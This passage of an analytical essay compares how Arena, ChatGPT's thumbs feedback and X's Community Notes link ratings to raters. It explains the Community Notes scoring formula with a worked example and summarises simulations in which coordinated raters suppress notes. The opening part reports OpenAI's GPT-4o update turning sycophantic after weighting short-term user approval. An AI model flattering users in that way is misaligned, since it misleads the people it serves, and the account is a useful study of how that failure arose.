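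Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests bad faith. Users who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer presumably liked it, so they were using the button as intended. People in a small trial of the update also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because users responded positively. Looking for unusual accounts would not have helped, because the misleading feedback came from ordinary users. An agreement model could have made things worse by giving the testers a low score for disagreeing with the majority.

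Longer links might also have helped OpenAI measure whether users stayed satisfied. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A click can't measure that, and a link that lasts only one session would be too short. To find out whether people who enjoyed an answer in April were glad of it in June, the company has to recognise them in June, or at least know which version of the model they had used.

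### How Community Notes uses lasting aliases

When a post on X is misleading, contributors to Community Notes can write a note that corrects it or adds context. Other contributors then rate whether the note is helpful. Each contributor has an alias that differs from their X account name. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring program, and identifies each contributor in the data by a code that stays the same over time. Anyone can therefore link a contributor's ratings to each other, but only X can routinely link them to an account.

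The program looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. Its central formula predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

rating ≈ μ + g + h + v × w

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, g is how generous the rater is, h is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoints, v is the rater's viewpoint, and w is the note's slant. The predicted rating is higher when v and w have the same sign, which means the note suits the rater's views, and lower when their signs differ.

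The program searches for the numbers that best fit all the ratings at once, with a penalty that keeps them small unless the data support larger ones. It is not given anyone's political views. X shows a note publicly as helpful only if its h is high enough.

Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. In the first camp, 90 of 100 raters approve of note A, but only 1 of 10 in the second do. Note B gets 70% approval in each camp. Overall, A has the higher approval rate, 83% against 70%. To fit A's ratings, the formula must predict 0.9 for the first camp and 0.1 for the second. If μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous and the penalty is negligible, then A has a slant of 0.4 and an h of 0.3, while B has no slant and an h of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, X would publish B and not A.

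This works only because each rater keeps the same alias. A single rating reveals almost nothing about the rater's viewpoint, so the program has to estimate it from many ratings of different notes. If every rating came under a new alias, the program would have only 110 unconnected ratings, most of them positive, and could not detect that most of A's supporters belonged to one camp.

The links also protect honest minorities better than the agreement models do. In the earlier example about abortion, the Dawid–Skene model counted a minority rater's votes as evidence against her own view. The Community Notes formula instead attributes her disagreement to her viewpoint, and her approval counts most when a note goes against that viewpoint. The program also scores contributors by how well their past ratings matched the final decisions, then recalculates the notes' scores without those who matched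 too rarely.

The main formula has just one number for viewpoint, however. Someone whose opinions don't fit the main division between contributors may look merely erratic.

The aliases give contributors only limited protection. Anyone can download the data, run the program and get an estimate of each contributor's viewpoint, which on political notes is close to a political profile. Contributors are therefore protected only as long as nobody connects their alias to them, and a revealing detail in a single note could be enough to make that connection.

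### Coordinated raters on Community Notes

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that coordinated raters could suppress every helpful note of the kind they targeted, without affecting other notes, once they made up about 20% of all raters. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) puts the danger zone at 5–20%. Simulations can show what the Community Notes formula would allow, but not how often anyone on X manipulates ratings this way.

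Contributors choose which notes to rate, and *Needs More Ratings* reports that they are disproportionately likely to rate content they disagree with. A coordinated group could therefore make up a fifth of those who rate a particular note, even if it is a tiny share of all contributors. Random assignment protects annotation companies against small groups, but X can't use it unless it starts deciding who rates which notes.

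The public links make coordination easier to investigate. If notes of one kind suddenly stop appearing, a researcher can look for aliases that began voting alike at the same time.

X has tightened its rating thresholds. Since late 2025 it has also run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. This lets useful notes appear sooner but probably gives each rater more influence. Other researchers have proposed filtering out unreliable raters or adding a term for each rater's quality to the formula, similar to the competence term for the Bradley–Terry model. *Needs More Ratings* proposes keeping the scorer and using its earlier decisions to judge when a new note has enough support. All of these methods depend on histories that X stores under lasting codes.

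It is also hard to predict how well any of these changes will work. *Needs More Ratings* points out that nobody has formally described what this type of scoring guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by experiment.

### Comparing the three systems

| System | What links the ratings | Who can use the link | What it allows | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | A network address or an account | Arena; outsiders get less, and only session codes in the 2025 data | Comparing a voter with others on the same two models | The 2024 test flagged 13 of 25 unusual voters and one of 25 ordinary ones |
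| Thumbs in ChatGPT | An account, if the user has logged in | OpenAI | Limiting each account's influence and measuring later satisfaction | Honest feedback contributed to a flattering model; OpenAI's account has no figures on bad faith |
| Community Notes | A lasting alias | Everyone, but only X knows the account behind it | Estimating viewpoints, scoring raters and finding coordinated groups | In simulations, coordinated groups of 5–20% suppressed targeted notes |

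The evidence in the last column comes from a trial on 50 people, an account of one failure and a set of simulations, so it can't show which system resists bad faith best. The systems also make different mistakes. Arena always produces a ranking, so poor votes put models in the wrong order. Community Notes doesn't publish a note when only one side approves it, so a hostile group can do harm by preventing agreement. OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' clicks with other training signals, and the damage depended on how much weight it gave the clicks.

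Community Notes makes the most use of its links, but Arena and ChatGPT could not simply copy its formula, which needs many people to rate the same item. A person on Arena or ChatGPT usually judges an answer that nobody else has seen. Arena would have to show some answers to several visitors, which would leave fewer votes for new questions. ChatGPT would have to show one user's conversation to others, which would be a serious breach of privacy unless the user had agreed. An annotation company could use the formula more easily because it already gives the same items to several raters and can keep each rater's code for the length of a project. It could estimate viewpoints from those ratings without publishing them, so readers would not get a political profile of each rater.
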